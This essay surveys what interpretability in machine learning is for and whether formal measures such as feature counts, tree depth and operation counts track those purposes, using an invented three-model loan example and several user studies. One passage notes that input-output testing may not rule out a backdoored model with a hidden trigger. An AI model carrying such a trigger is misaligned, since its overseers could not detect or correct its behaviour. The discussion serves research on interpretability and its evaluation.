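# What interpretability is for, and whether its formal measures capture those purposes

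## What people want from an interpretable model

Interpretability, in machine learning, is how well people can understand how a model arrives at its outputs. The models in question are mostly predictive ones. A predictive model takes in facts about a case (its features) and returns a guess about something nobody knows yet: whether a borrower will repay, whether a patient will survive pneumonia, what a flat will sell for. Developers rarely write the whole procedure by hand. They pick a general form, such as a weighted sum or a tree of yes-or-no questions, and run a training algorithm, which adjusts the numbers inside that form until the guesses fit a stock of past cases with known outcomes. Then they try the result on other past cases that played no part in training. The share it gets right is the model's accuracy. (For a quantity like a price, a score of how close the predictions come to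 the outcomes does the same job.)

Calculating a model's accuracy requires only its predictions and the outcomes, so nobody has to look inside it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) inferred from this that when people ask for interpretability as well as accuracy, they must want something that accuracy on past cases doesn't measure. In one of his examples, an employer wants productive staff but also wants to hire ethically and legally, and those last two aims are hard to express as a number for an algorithm to maximise. In other cases, the problem is that the conditions in which the model is used differ from the past cases it was trained on.

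Developers have two broad ways of supplying the understanding. One is to use a model that a person can read as it stands. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these glass-box models: their decision logic is explicit by design and small enough for a human to take in. The other is to leave the model as complicated as it is and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of its output that a separate method produces after training. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, describe several such methods. LIME, for instance, fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour in the neighbourhood of a single case, as a way of estimating which features mattered there. A counterfactual explanation gives the changes to the case that would have led to a different output. Post-hoc methods cost no accuracy, since the model stays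 as it was, but the account may not match what the model does. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach liken many of them to justifications after the fact. ("Explainability" and "intelligibility" circulate as near-synonyms of interpretability, and researchers have not settled how they differ, if they do.)

### Three loan models and one applicant

Suppose a lender is choosing between three models for deciding who gets a loan. The lender, the models and all the figures are invented.

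| Model | How it decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | Approves anyone with at least 7 years of credit history | 78% |
| B | Works out a points score and approves at 50 or more | 81% |
| C | Adds up the outputs of 500 decision trees of depth 4 | 83% |

Model B's score comes from one line of arithmetic:

score = 50 + 2 × (years of credit history) + 3 × (income in $10,000s) − 0.25 × (percentage of card limit used) − 5 × (late payments)

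A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to the next question and the last leads to a number. In a tree of depth 4, reaching that number takes at most four questions. Model C adds up the numbers from its 500 trees and approves if the total exceeds a threshold.

An applicant has 3 years of credit history, an income of $40,000, one late payment and a card balance at 80% of its limit. Model A refuses her because 3 years is less than 7. Model B starts her at 50 points, adds 6 for her history and 12 for her income, and subtracts 20 for the card balance and 5 for the late payment. Her score is 43, seven points short of approval. Model C also refuses her, but to check its decision by hand she would have to answer up to 2,000 questions and add 500 numbers.

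Some real models resemble Model B. Lipton points to FICO, the American credit-scoring company, which reported in 2011 that it trained its credit models with logistic regression, a method that turns a weighted sum into a probability. FICO gave interpretability as a reason for the choice. The models' features included the average age of a person's accounts, a debt ratio and the number of late payments.

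### The purposes

People have different questions about an interpretable model. *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for a common framework for explanation methods, gives three examples: a developer may want to inspect the data or the model's structure, a domain expert may ask whether a prediction agrees with what the field knows, and the person affected by a prediction may ask why it was made and what could change it. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) sorts people by their role in relation to the system, but Suresh, Gomez and colleagues think this is too coarse in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021). Debugging, for example, is usually considered a developer's need, yet the people who live with a model's mistakes are often better placed to notice them. The purposes below are therefore not tied to particular roles, and one person can have several.

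Trust comes up in nearly everything written on the subject, and it is the hardest of these goals to define. Lipton observes that if trust only means confidence that the model performs well, a good accuracy figure ought to be enough, and interpretability is unnecessary. If it means feeling at ease, a person can feel at ease with a bad model. A better goal is warranted trust, which comes from a model's actual reliability and matches it. Interpretability can therefore sometimes succeed by lowering trust. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach retell a case from the writer Cathy O'Neil in which a teacher-evaluation system recorded a dramatic change in one teacher's quality from one year to the next. If the school's administrators had known that the system used only students' test scores, they could have relied on it less.

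The same chapter describes an opposite case, in which an analytics lead at a tax agency felt pressure to give customers the logic of the agency's models and so chose simpler models over more complex ones. That may well have been sensible, but the gain was in acceptance, and people can accept a model more readily without their trust matching its reliability any better. Lipton adds that it matters *where* a model goes wrong. An accuracy of 81% doesn't show this. People lose nothing by handing over control if the model's mistakes fall on cases they also get wrong, but a human supervisor is worth keeping if the mistakes fall on cases people find easy.

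Clinicians, judges and loan officers, who make the final decision with a model's output in front of them, care about decision quality. They want to decide better with the model than without it. The natural test is to compare their errors with and without the model, and to check whether the model alone would have made fewer still. Suresh and colleagues describe doctors who wanted to know a diagnostic tool's specific limitations so that they could allow for them. Lipton gives the analogy of a doctoral student who asks her adviser where to send a paper. If he just names a conference, she can't combine his knowledge with her own. A loan officer who knows that an applicant's late payment was the bank's own error can add five points to the applicant's Model B score and see that the new total, 48, still falls short. With Model C, the officer would have to run the model again on the corrected record,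 which is not hard for someone with access to the model.

Developers and regulators want safety, as does anyone who would be harmed if a model failed. They want to find faults before those faults do damage, so interpretability succeeds here when it reveals a fault that ordinary testing would have missed and somebody fixes it. For a small predictive model this mostly means debugging, but the stakes look different for large neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of arithmetic with a vast number of adjustable values. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) ask whether testing inputs and outputs alone could ever rule out a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. They argue that nobody can fully establish what such a system is optimising for without interpretability, though this is a claim in a position paper, not an experimental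 result. The paper also proposes a demanding standard of success, under which a finding about a model is actionable if it leads someone to make a decision outside interpretability research that they would not otherwise have made.

The refused applicant might want recourse, or she might want to contest the decision. Recourse is a change she can make that would turn the refusal into an approval, and it succeeds if she makes the change and gets the loan. Contesting the decision means showing that it was wrong. Lipton argues that to do this she needs reasons stated as claims that could be proved false, and a procedure for changing the decision if they are false. Suresh and colleagues note that lawyers, judges and activists may also want to contest decisions, often to change the whole system.

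Courts and regulators have had to decide how much explanation is enough. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract of €10 a month based on an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data went into the decision and how, and to challenge the result. The Court suggested telling people to what extent different data would have changed the outcome. It held that handing over the algorithm is not a sufficient explanation, even though a published algorithm is about as open as a model can get. American credit rules require less. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender must give the principal reasons for a refusal, and these must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. It need not explain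 how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

Scientific understanding differs from the other purposes because the people who want it may have no interest in using the model's predictions. Suresh and colleagues mention someone who wanted a model of surgeons' future performance in order to learn what drives good performance. Orgad and colleagues cite work that extracted new chess concepts from a neural network and taught them to human players. Success here means that people learn something about the world, or the game, that holds up when they test it independently. A readable model does not guarantee that. Training picks up associations, as Lipton stresses, and an unobserved cause may produce both of the associated variables. Model B takes off a quarter of a point for each percentage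 point of card limit used, but this does not show that paying down the card would make anyone more likely to repay a loan.

Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners why they had used an explanation method in a recent project. Respondents could pick several goals. Understanding patterns in data and enhancing trust were the choices of 58.8% each, while 52.9% chose debugging and only 8.8% chose compliance with regulations. The sample is small and includes only people who work with these methods, and refused applicants would presumably answer differently.

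### Motives and properties

Lipton's own list of motives overlaps with the purposes above. It runs: trust, causality, transferability (whether a model still works when conditions change), informativeness, and fair and ethical decision-making. Alongside it he set out the properties that researchers credited with making models interpretable. Post-hoc explanation is one family. The other he called transparency, and he divided it into three levels:

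- **Simulatability:** a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** each input, number and calculation in the model has an intuitive explanation of its own.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the training algorithm, for example well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution.

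He found both the motives and the properties "diverse and occasionally discordant". Credit scoring shows how the motives can clash. A borrower who knows that using a large share of her credit limit lowers her score can ask for a higher limit and go on spending as before. Her score then rises even though she is no more able to repay, which makes it a worse predictor. Openness that helps the applicant can therefore hurt the lender.

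A model can also have one of these properties without another. A weighted sum over thousands of features has algorithmic transparency, but nobody can simulate it. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) asked "Is a linear model interpretable?" and answered differently for different senses of the word. He said it is interpretable in the sense of being simple, but "decidedly not" in the sense of explaining which dynamics in the world it depends on. He thought the answers were nearly reversed for human decision-makers, who can explain their actions by reference to how the world works, though no one can step through the workings of their brains.

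The more serious problem is that the two lists do not match. The definition of simulatability does not guarantee that a person who can simulate a model will trust it to the right degree, catch its errors or get a loan. Lipton complained that the techniques then under study did not fit the pressing problems, and that little published work on interpretability addressed whether people could contest a decision. He based this on a critical reading of the literature, not a count of papers.

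Moshkovitz and colleagues later made a related count, using a language model to answer a fixed set of questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 77% of the papers presented new methods, but only 11% formally defined what the explanation was supposed to achieve, and only 11% included a user study. These percentages are approximate, since the language model agreed with the researchers on 88% of the 25 answers they checked. The count also omits conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Even so, the figures give little reason to think that the field has since connected the properties it studies to its purposes.

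In practice, many people treat simplicity as the measure of interpretability without connecting it to what interpretability is for. The lender's three models rank A, B, C by simplicity and C, B, A by accuracy. Does the simplicity ranking match how well the models serve any of the purposes?

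## Interpretability as a means to other ends

A lender that chooses Model A over Model C gives up five percentage points of accuracy. Defending that choice by appeal to interpretability takes an argument of several steps, and people who recommend simple models rarely write them all out. Let G stand for one of the purposes above, such as safety or recourse, and let M stand for a formal property of a model, such as having few features or being a decision tree. The argument then runs:

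1. We want G.
2. People understand a model better if it has M.
3. Understanding the model better advances G.
4. Nothing else advances G as well at lower cost.

So we should choose models with M, even if they are somewhat less accurate.

Premise 1 states a preference, and few people would object to any of the purposes. The other premises are factual claims, and any of them can be false while the rest are true. They yield three tests for a formal measure of interpretability, meaning a quantity or label that someone can read off the model without watching anybody use it:

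- **Validity** (premise 2): the measure rises and falls with people's actual understanding of the model.
- **Relevance** (premise 3): the understanding it indicates advances the purpose.
- **Necessity** (premise 4): no other means serves the purpose as well at lower cost.

Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, uses much the same terms to ask whether formal measures serve the values behind them.

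A measure can fail any of the tests. The feature count fails on validity if the lender replaces Model B's four features with a single "risk index" bought from a data broker, because the count drops from four to one but nobody understands the decisions any better. Model A fails on relevance for a refused applicant who needs the loan this year. She can understand the model completely, but she learns from it that she must wait four years. Interpretability fails on necessity if the lender can help her without it. The lender could rerun Model C on altered copies of her record until it found a change that she can make and that gets her approved. Nobody would have to read the 500 trees, and the lender would keep its 83% accuracy.

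### Krishnan's objections and Fazelpour's

The philosopher Krishnan argued against the demand for interpretability in 2020. According to *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Buchholz, 2022), Krishnan holds that words like "interpretability" have no precise definition and hide the real goals, such as safety and non-discrimination.

Part of Krishnan's argument is that nobody has given "interpretability" and related terms a precise sense for algorithms. People who call for interpretability are trying to solve some problem, and an imprecise term makes that harder. It also makes formal measures hard to assess. If a researcher proposes that a model is interpretable when it has at most ten features, we have no adequate account of the concept to check the proposal against.

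Someone who complains that a model is a black box, with workings that people can't follow, usually wants something further, such as a justification for a decision or an assurance that the model does not discriminate. Interpreting the model may be one way to get it. Krishnan objects that people treat this one possible solution as if it were the problem, and then stop looking for others. A lender worried about discrimination, for instance, can compare Model C's approval and error rates across groups of applicants without examining its trees. Krishnan recommends that, where possible, people discuss the ends directly.

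Fazelpour criticizes the measures of interpretability more than the word. He finds a considerable disconnect between why people want interpretability (for trust, better decisions, safety or recourse) and how researchers technically define it (as low complexity, separable variables or a certain type of model). In one example, which he takes from Lu and colleagues (2019), people lost trust in an algorithm's predictions when they saw that a simple decision tree had produced them, although the tree's simplicity was meant to invite trust. This is a problem for anyone who equates simplicity with trust, but less so if the goal is warranted trust, because Fazelpour describes the simpler model as also the less accurate one, so some loss of trust may have been right.

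Accuracy can fail a validity test too. A hospital may want to know which patients have severe healthcare needs, but need is hard to record, so a developer trains the model to predict spending on care instead. Fazelpour cites work by Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) in which spending was an especially unreliable proxy for the needs of Black patients. The model's accuracy score measures how well it predicts spending. Anyone who weighs interpretability against accuracy may therefore be comparing two scores that don't measure what they care about.

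Apart from the decision tree, Fazelpour supports the claim that formal measures are disconnected from interpretability's purposes mainly by citing Lipton and Krishnan, who rely on conceptual analysis and readings of the literature. This is enough to show that nobody should assume a measure tracks a purpose, but not that every measure fails for every purpose. Fazelpour doesn't make that stronger claim, and he thinks interpretability, suitably specified, can be critical in many settings.

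### Does vagueness defeat a measure with a stated purpose?

Vagueness is a serious problem for the claim that Model B is interpretable. It is much less of a problem if the lender instead claims that loan officers catch more wrongly recorded late payments with Model B than with Model C. That claim doesn't depend on what "interpretability" means, and a trial with loan officers could show that it is false. Lipton similarly asked that anyone who makes a claim about interpretability fix a specific definition, and that anyone who offers post-hoc explanations state an objective and show evidence that the explanations achieve it.

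Buchholz gives a more systematic version, based on means-end epistemology, the view that people with particular aims for their beliefs ought to adopt the means that further those aims. Before judging an explanation method, we have to decide what it should explain, to whom, and why. For example, LIME was designed for a system's users, while counterfactual explanations suit the people affected by a model's decisions. On this account, researchers disagree about methods because they are pursuing different ends.

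So Krishnan's point about meaning doesn't rule out a measure made for one stated purpose, but it does limit what success on that measure would show. If loan officers catch more recording errors with Model B, it doesn't follow that refused applicants can contest its decisions more easily, or that Model B is "more interpretable" in general.

The point about alternatives still holds, and stating the purpose makes it clearer. Buchholz's account helps people choose among ways of explaining a model, but it leaves out the option of doing without an explanation. Once the lender says it wants to catch wrongly recorded late payments, somebody may point out that a letter asking applicants to check their records would catch them more cheaply than a readable model.

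In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give a general reason why understanding can be hard to replace. They trace the need for it to *incompleteness*, which means that the people who set up the problem have left out something they care about, often because they can't write it down. Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify their uncertainty about a missile's location, but nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, or every bias that a lender might later regret. In one of their examples, a clinical system aims to control cholesterol but ignores how likely patients are to stick to the treatment. People can't test for an omission they haven't thought of, but someone who can see how the model works may notice it.

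Doshi-Velez and Kim don't think every system needs to be interpretable. They consider explanation unnecessary if bad outputs have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the system so well in real use that they trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples include postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. They also note that researchers on fairness and privacy wrote down formal criteria and then made progress without needing interpretability, which is very close to what Krishnan recommends. They disagree with Krishnan about how much need for interpretability remains once people have formalised what they can.

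Incompleteness alone does not establish premise 4. Even if ordinary testing misses some faults, people reading the model might miss the same ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanations only one of the ways to make such gaps visible. Finding out whether explanations work better than the alternatives requires experiments.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the possible experiments by how close they come to real use. The loan examples in the table are additions.

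| Level | Who takes part | What happens | With the loan models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users, usually experts | They do the real task or part of it | Loan officers decide real applications with Model B or Model C, and researchers compare their errors |
| Human-grounded | Often lay people | They do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one | Volunteers study a model and predict its decisions on new applicants |
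| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A researcher computes a formal measure | The researcher counts features |

They suggest three kinds of simplified task, in which people choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a given input, or work out what would have to change for the model to give a different output. The last two test validity fairly directly because they measure a form of understanding. The first is riskier because people may prefer an explanation that misleads them.

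An application-grounded experiment tests validity and relevance together. If loan officers do no better with Model B, we can't tell from the result alone whether they failed to understand it or understood it but didn't benefit. To test necessity, the experiment must also include an alternative to the model's explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing them with explanations that humans produce to help other humans do the task. A full test would also include an alternative that involves no explanation, such as the lender's letter to applicants.

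Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so a proxy that doesn't require them is attractive. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such a proxy most appropriate when researchers have already validated the class of models or the measure with people. They say it may also be appropriate when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. The last two conditions may justify using a proxy without evidence from people, but they are not reasons to believe that it tracks understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore want researchers' claims to match their evaluations. A researcher who has only counted features can claim to have found an algorithm that produces models with fewer features, but should not claim that loan officers will make better decisions.

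They proposed finding out which proxies suit which tasks by building a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns, and measured performance in each cell. One cell might record how well a decision tree of depth less than 4 helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30. Algorithms could then search for hidden factors that make tasks or methods alike. They admitted this would be expensive because every cell would need its own study in a real application.

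In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim also offered hypotheses about what the factors might be. One is time, since a doctor at a bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may have days. Another is expertise, since experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one. If they do, counting a model's parts could rank two models in the wrong order for the people who use them.

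### When the proxy becomes the target

Even a validated proxy can stop working. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) applies Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose researchers find that a score matches people's judgements on an initial set of systems. If developers then build new systems mainly to raise the score, those systems will differ from the ones the researchers checked, and the score may no longer reflect the quality it was used to measure.

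Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far a score can rise while explanations stay the same. They studied models that classify text, with post-hoc explanations that highlight the words that supposedly mattered. One common score, comprehensiveness, is the drop in the model's confidence when someone deletes the highlighted words:

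comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence on the text without the highlighted words

If a model is 70% confident that a film review is positive, and 40% confident after the words in the explanation are deleted, the score is 0.3. A large drop supposedly means that the explanation includes the words the model relied on.

The researchers trained a detector to recognise whether a text had words missing, which is easy because texts with deleted words look odd. They built it into a wrapper that passed intact texts to the original model as usual, but set the confidence in the original answer to zero when the detector found that the highlighted words had been removed. On film reviews, the wrapper raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 for one explanation method without changing predictive performance. Even randomly highlighted words scored 0.65 with the wrapper, whereas the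 best genuine method scored 0.38 without it.

Hsia and colleagues deliberately tried to game the scores, so their result shows that a score can fail to track explanation quality, not that it usually does. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) provides some evidence on the other side. It reports a search for explanations that did as well as possible on a chosen pair of scores. Those explanations were also competitive on three of four other scores, though random explanations did best on the fourth. But all of these scores assume that changing important words should change the prediction a lot, and none of them involves a person, so their agreement is weak evidence that the explanations help anybody understand the model.

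The same danger applies to simple models. An algorithm that penalises each extra feature gives developers a reason to combine several features into one, like the broker's risk index. This lowers the feature count whether or not anyone understands the model better.

### Judging interpretability by what people do with it

Researchers are less tempted to rely on a proxy if they have to show a real-world result. This requirement is central to Orgad and colleagues' 2026 proposal to judge interpretability research by the decisions it changes. They rate each piece of work on two scales. *Concreteness* is how precisely the work specifies an action. "Could inform safety research" is near the bottom of this scale, and exact instructions for implementing a change are at the top. *Validation* is how much evidence there is that the action helps outside interpretability research.

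Work can be high on one scale and low on the other. Their examples of concrete but untested work include ways of verifying scientific models so that people will trust the models' predictions. The research that taught chess players new concepts is high on both scales. Some exploratory work is low on both but still useful later. For example, an account of certain network layers as a kind of memory included no recommendations for action, but other researchers used it to develop methods for editing what a model has stored.

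The proposal includes something like the necessity test. Orgad and colleagues criticise comparing interpretability methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve", and ask for comparisons with ordinary alternatives. For language models, these include rewriting the instructions or training the model further, and on one benchmark both often beat interpretability methods at steering a model's behaviour. For methods meant to help users, they want to know whether people do the task better or faster, which they expect will require experiments on people. They say the field does not yet reward such work much. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable.

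Counting only changed decisions leaves out improvements in trust. Suppose an auditor reads Model B closely and finds nothing wrong, and the lender goes on using it as planned. No decision has changed, but the lender now has better grounds for trusting the model. Warranted trust is one of the purposes of interpretability, and the proposal lists better-calibrated trust among its intended improvements, so a fair application would have to give the audit some credit.

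### Understanding for its own sake

All of this assumes that people want interpretability for the sake of something else, an assumption some researchers reject. Neel Nanda's post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* urged researchers to ground their work in a meaningful goal and check progress on a proxy task, though it left room for projects that begin in curiosity. One commenter replied that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will change the world, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples.

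Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, answered Nanda with a story about glass. In 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, made spectacles, which were practical and very valuable. In 1609, Galileo ground his own lenses from Murano glass and impressed the Venetian Senate by showing them ships fifty miles away. Then he pointed his telescope at the sky, which had no obvious practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity, because for the first time people have a second example of intelligence and can take it apart. He wants researchers to ask what thinking is even if there is no practical reason to.

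A reader objected that Galileo had not been idle, since he was already working on the great questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised the post. He wrote that he was not recommending "idle random musings" and that some questions matter more than others.

Orgad and colleagues read Bau as arguing that nobody can yet predict which research will be useful. They don't disagree, and reply that not all work has to be actionable immediately. This answers the claim that curiosity eventually leads to something useful, but Bau also thinks the questions are worth asking even if it never does. Bau's view seems right for research, but curiosity is a poor reason for a lender to use Model A. The lender would get about five more predictions wrong per hundred applicants, and the applicants would bear much of the harm for the sake of somebody else's curiosity.

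If G is understanding itself, premise 3 is trivially true, but the other factual premises still need support. Bau's own research is a counterexample to premise 4, since he studies large neural networks by taking them apart, without first replacing them with simple models. Premise 2 is doubtful too, even in physics, where short equations have a very good record.

Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, examined research on algorithms that search data for equations. They list 16 works, all of which connect interpretability with sparsity, meaning short expressions made of familiar functions. Only two also connect it with the physical mechanism behind the equation. Rowan and Doostan argue that sparsity is not sufficient for a scientist, and use a thought experiment about a beam with a force F on its free end. An algorithm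 might find that the displacement u of that end is

u = λ₁F − λ₂F²

where λ₁ and λ₂ are positive numbers fitted to the data. An engineer recognises the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as a stiffening effect. She also knows better than to believe the equation's prediction that, past a certain point, pushing harder bends the beam less. Now let F be hours of study and u a test result. The equation is just as short, but it is no longer clear what the terms stand for, or where the equation stops making sense. The engineer's understanding came from what she already knew about beams.

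Rowan and Doostan also argue that sparsity is not necessary for interpretability. Their example is a long, tangled formula of logarithms and exponentials that an algorithm found for the energy stored in a stretched material. They concede that nobody can interpret the formula by inspection, but they call it interpretable because its place in the theory of materials is clear. They would say the same if it were an ordinary neural network. This half of the argument is less convincing. A scientist may know that the formula gives stored energy and still not know how the energy depends on the stretching, which is presumably one of the things she wanted to learn.

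Rowan and Doostan's own definition counts a learned model as interpretable if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it fills an empirical gap in a model derived that way. Oddly, this means that the discovery of a new basic principle is never interpretable. But the definition explains their view of Kepler, whose laws of planetary motion were short and accurate, though he had no idea why they held. Newton derived them from his mechanics and his law of gravity some 70 years later. Rowan and Doostan still see a use for sparsity, because somebody is more likely to find a derivation for a short equation than for a large neural network.

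## Counting features, rules and operations

Sparsity and the feature count both concern a model's complexity, which is its size. What researchers count depends on the type of model.

For a weighted sum like Model B, researchers count the non-zero coefficients. A coefficient is the number that multiplies a feature, so a feature with a coefficient of zero has no effect on the score. For a decision tree, they use the depth, which is the number of questions on the longest route from the first question to a final answer, or the node count, which is the number of questions in the whole tree (some researchers also count the final answers). For a set of if-then rules, they count the rules and the conditions in each one. Every tree is equivalent to a set of rules with one rule per final answer, which is why *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) treats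 the number of final answers as a critical measure of a tree's complexity.

None of these counts is much use for comparing a tree with a weighted sum. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) proposed the runtime operation count, which applies to both. It is the number of elementary steps, such as comparisons and additions, that a computer performs to get one prediction from the model. It is meant to also reflect how much work a person would have to do to get the same prediction by hand, and so to measure what Lipton called simulatability.

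### One prediction or the whole model

A model can be large even though each prediction uses only a small part of it. A tree of depth *d* contains up to 2^*d* − 1 questions, but no prediction uses more than *d* of them. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) distinguishes the size of the explanation for a single prediction from the size of the explanation for the whole tree. In a model that adds up a contribution from every feature, the two sizes are equal, because every term affects every prediction.

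Suppose the lender used one balanced tree of depth 10, in which every route has ten questions. The tree would contain 1,023 questions and 1,024 final answers. A refused applicant could check her decision in ten steps, but an auditor who wanted to know how the tree treats everybody would have to read 1,024 rules with ten conditions each. Another level of questions would add one step for the applicant and double the number of rules for the auditor. So anyone who calls such a tree simple or complex has to say whether they mean the length of a route or the number of rules.

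The table gives both kinds of count for the lender's three models. It assumes that Model C uses the same four features as Model B and that all its trees are balanced. Each comparison, multiplication, addition or subtraction counts as one operation, and looking up a number isn't counted.

| Count | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that affect the output | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Depth | 1 | not a tree | 4 in each tree |
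| Questions in the whole model | 1 | not a tree | 7,500 |
| Rules | 2, with 1 condition each | not rules | 8,000, with 4 conditions each |
| Operations for one prediction | 1 | 9 | 2,500 |

Model B's nine operations are four multiplications, four additions or subtractions, and the comparison with 50. Model C takes 2,000 comparisons to get through its trees, 499 additions to combine the results, and one comparison with the threshold. Models B and C are equally complex by feature count, even though Model C takes about 280 times as many operations.

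The operation count depends heavily on the counting rule. Slack and colleagues used a program to log the computer's operations, and it recorded three at each question in a tree: looking up a value, checking whether the route had ended, and making the comparison. In their worked example, one input goes through five questions and takes 17 operations, while another input to the same tree goes through ten questions and takes 32. Both totals are two more than three times the number of questions. By that rule, Model A takes five operations, not one. The order of the lender's models stays the same, but a figure like "32 operations" means little without the counting rule.

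Researchers also have to decide which parts of a system to count. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026), which concerns programs that play the video game Seaquest, uses the number of rules and the average number of conditions checked per decision to measure interpretability "without human studies". An older program had 16 rules and averaged about 24 checks per decision. The new one has two to four rules and averages three checks or slightly fewer, which the paper describes as well within the limits of human working memory. But the new program's rules only choose among skills, which neural networks carry out, and the paper acknowledges that its counts exclude those networks. Someone who follows the rules can therefore learn which skill the program will pick, but not how the program will move while using it.

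### Working out predictions by hand

Slack and colleagues tested their count on people. They recruited 1,000 participants online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried their best. Each participant saw a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network. They trained the models on invented data with two, three or five unnamed features, so that participants could not use background knowledge. The tree was shown as a flow chart, and the other two as worksheets with blanks for the result of each multiplication and addition.

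In the simulation task, participants ran the model on a given input and answered yes or no. Then, in the "what if" task, the researchers changed one number in the input and asked whether the answer would now be yes or no. Participants could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. Guessing would get half the answers right on either task.

| Model type | Simulation correct | "What if" correct | Both correct |
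|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The network's 54% is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The 64% for logistic regression is perhaps more surprising, since people usually count logistic regression among the most interpretable models, and these examples had at most five features. Participants would score 64% if about 27% of them worked out the answer and the rest guessed.

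The worksheet may have been harder than necessary. Its last step asked people to calculate 1 ÷ (1 + 2.7^(−total)) and answer yes if the result was above 0.5. The result is above 0.5 exactly when the total is above zero, so people could have skipped the calculation and checked whether the total was positive. Two procedures that always give the same answer can therefore have different operation counts, so the count depends partly on how someone writes the model down.

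People took longer as the operation count rose, whether on the simulation task, the "what if" task or the two combined. Some participants spent more than half an hour on a neural network. The evidence on mistakes is weaker. Accuracy clearly fell as the count rose for trees, but there was no clear trend for regressions or neural networks, so Slack and colleagues overstate the result when they say that accuracy fell with the operation count. Every network they tested also used more operations than any of the regressions, so they can't separate the effect of more operations from the effect of a different type of model.

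The same difficulty affects Slack and colleagues' suggestion that people struggle with models of more than about 100 operations. Only the largest networks were that big, and the researchers acknowledge that people may have failed because these models were networks, not because of the number of operations.

### Lines, terms and new concepts

To find out which kinds of complexity matter, researchers have to vary them one at a time within a single type of model. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) did this with decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules where the reader looks for the rule that applies. The rules described the food preferences of imaginary aliens, or the drugs that suited them, again so that participants couldn't rely on background knowledge. Participants had to work out what the rules recommended, check a recommendation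 against the rules, or say whether a changed input would make a difference. The researchers recruited 900 people and kept roughly 370. Most of the others had failed the practice questions.

An extra line in the decision set added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, an extra term in each rule's output added about two, and a new concept added about six. Repeating the input conditions more often had no statistically reliable effect. The effect of new concepts was reliable for both food and drugs, while the effects of lines and output terms were reliable for only one of the two.

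A new concept here is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules. For example, a decision set might define "windy" as "checking the news or coughing" and then use "windy" in later rules. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled the combination out each time, although Lage and colleagues had expected definitions to help by breaking long rules into shorter ones. The researchers suspect that the definitions made the rules harder to scan. Definitions add lines but shorten each one, so minimising rule length can produce a model that people read more slowly.

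None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, perhaps partly because of the study's design. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed and had excluded people who got the practice questions wrong, so extra difficulty would mainly show up as extra time. Participants did make more mistakes when asked whether a changed input would matter than when asked what the rules recommended, even though the rules were equally complex.

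Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) reported an earlier version of the experiment, which used only the checking task, in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* Accuracy fell slightly as the decision sets got longer, but most of the effects on accuracy were small and unreliable. Each extra line added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds, about three times the later estimate. The direction of the effect on time therefore seems reliable, but its size is uncertain.

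For other kinds of model, there is evidence that size causes mistakes. Lage and colleagues cite an experiment on housing prices in which people simulated a model less accurately when its explanation was longer. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) found that people answered questions about larger models less accurately, more slowly and less confidently.

### Longer rules can be easier to believe

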